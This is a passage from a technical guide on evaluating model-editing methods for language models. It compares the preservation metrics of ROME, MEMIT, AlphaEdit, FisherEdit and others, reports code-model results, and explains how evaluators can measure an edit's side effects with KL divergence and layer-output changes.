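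Evaluators can check a model's code by running it. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) taught three code models invented changes to Python functions, such as a new name for "tuple". They then tested the models on 924 problems involving unchanged functions. The table gives the share of problems solved in at least one of five attempts, after a single edit and after successive edits.

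| Editor | CodeLlama | CodeQwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning with a size limit | 88 / 40 | 92 / 35 | 80 / 33 |
| GRACE | 92 / 92 | 93 / 95 | 83 / 81 |
| ROME | 45 / 0 | 75 / 0 | 36 / 0 |
| MEMIT | 37 / 0 | 81 / 0 | 28 / 0 |

The perfect scores before editing suggest that the test kept only problems the models had already solved. If so, the models would fail some of these problems on new samples even without an edit, which may explain part of GRACE's drop. The losses with ROME and MEMIT are much larger. Size-limited fine-tuning did far better than either, though the editing methods differ in more than their metrics.

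A test that only checked whether code compiles would have missed some of these failures. After successive edits with the editor PMET, CodeQwen produced strings like "defdefdef". Python accepts such a string as a variable name, so every problem had an output that compiled, but none had an output that passed the tests.

### Matching tests to metrics

Each preservation metric makes certain changes cheap, which suggests where to look for damage.

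| Metric | What it protects | Changes it makes cheap | Test that would reveal them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit or identity weighting | Inputs with keys nearly perpendicular to the edited key, while the total update is small | Small changes to sensitive weights; side effects on common tokens | KL divergence on ordinary running text |
| Key covariance (ROME, MEMIT) | The layer's average output on the reference text | Changes along key directions that are rare in that text | Programming, arithmetic and other languages, with free generation |
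| Null-space projection (AlphaEdit) | Outputs along the few leading directions of the reference keys | Changes in all other directions, limited mainly by size | KL divergence on reference and unrelated text after many edits; a repeat without the projector |
| Diagonal Fisher information (FisherEdit) | Weights that individually affect answers in the calibration set | Changes that reinforce one another; gradual loss of confident answers | Confidently answered questions and written answers in other languages |
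| Loss curvature (CrispEdit, CurvDelta) | Average predictions on the reference data, for small updates | Changes in flat directions, including those that rare facts depend on | Rare and neighboring facts; KL divergence after the full update |
| Hand-written list | The listed concepts or facts | Changes to anything unlisted | Related concepts that the list leaves out |

The tests follow from the formulas and from failures in earlier experiments. They are a starting point, and passing one doesn't rule out other damage.

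### Checks for an evaluator

Evaluators should first find out which metric the editor used and which data it was computed from. An editing paper should report the reference text and its size, the edited layers, the penalty strength or cutoff, and which tests helped choose those settings. A good score on a test is less informative if the settings were tuned on it. Ability tests should also exclude the calibration data, as FisherEdit's did.

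The evaluator can test the edited model on two kinds of text, one from the same source as the preservation set and one as different from it as the intended uses allow. Failure on the same-source text suggests a faulty update or a penalty that is too weak. If the model does well on that text but poorly on the different text, the preservation set probably covers too little. Several dissimilar texts are better than one, because an editing method may outperform others on only some of them.

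The evaluator should record the KL divergence for each prompt as well as whether the answer is correct. An average can hide large changes on a few prompts, so the results should also include the largest divergences or their 99th percentile.

Evaluators should use the same instructions and stopping rule for free generation before and after the edit. If sampling is random, they should also run the unedited model twice to see how much its scores vary without an edit. Running the generated code or checking the final answer to a calculation is better than comparing tokens.

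Rare abilities need their own samples. If an ability accounts for one prompt in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it. Confident answers also need a separate score, because a series of edits can make the model less confident in them well before accuracy changes. Sorting prompts by the unedited model's confidence makes this decline visible.

### Computing the layer's change directly

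An evaluator with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other to get ΔW, and then check any text without questions or correct answers. The original model reads the text, and the evaluator records the key k at the edited layer for every token. The immediate change in the layer's output is

ΔW k

If the edit changed only one layer, with ΔW the change in its weights, then ΔW k is exactly the change in that layer's output at every token, because the edit hasn't affected anything before that layer. Comparing the length of ΔW k with that of the original output W k shows how large the change is. The generalized-eigenvalue bound limits the average squared length of ΔW k over a text.

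The covariance-weighted update from the earlier two-entry example, (0.01, 0.99), changes the output by about 1.09 on the reference key (10, 1) and −0.89 on (10, −1). It changes the output by 2.97 on the key (0, 3), which stands for computer code. Measuring the output change on a few lines of code would therefore reveal the exposed direction before anyone wrote a programming test.

With an editor like MEMIT, which changes several layers, the evaluator also has to run the edited model and record its key k′. The full change in the layer's output is

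ΔW k′ + W (k′ − k)

The first term comes from editing this layer, and the second from changes that arrived from earlier layers.

The change at a layer doesn't determine how much the predictions change, because later layers can amplify or suppress it. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, MEMIT with λ = 150,000 produced the same average change on the reference keys for CounterFact and zsRE edits at each of the five edited layers, to the reported precision. But the KL divergence on the test prompts was 0.13 for CounterFact and 0.45 for zsRE.

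Attention can also carry an edit's effect from one token to another, as CounterFact+ showed. The change may be large at the edited subject's token and close to zero at the token where the model answers, yet still alter the answer. An evaluator who checks only the last token's key would miss it. Free generation can also turn a slight change in one prediction into a completely different paragraph.

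A gradient gives a better estimate for a single edited layer. Let g be the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the layer's output at each token. The sum of gᵀΔW k over the prompt's tokens is a first-order estimate of how much the edit changes that log-probability, including effects that pass through attention. The estimate becomes unreliable for large changes.

The simpler calculation is still useful for deciding what to test. An evaluator can run it on millions of tokens, pick out the passages with the largest changes, and have both models continue them. The comparison should also include some passages with small changes, since the later layers may have amplified those changes.
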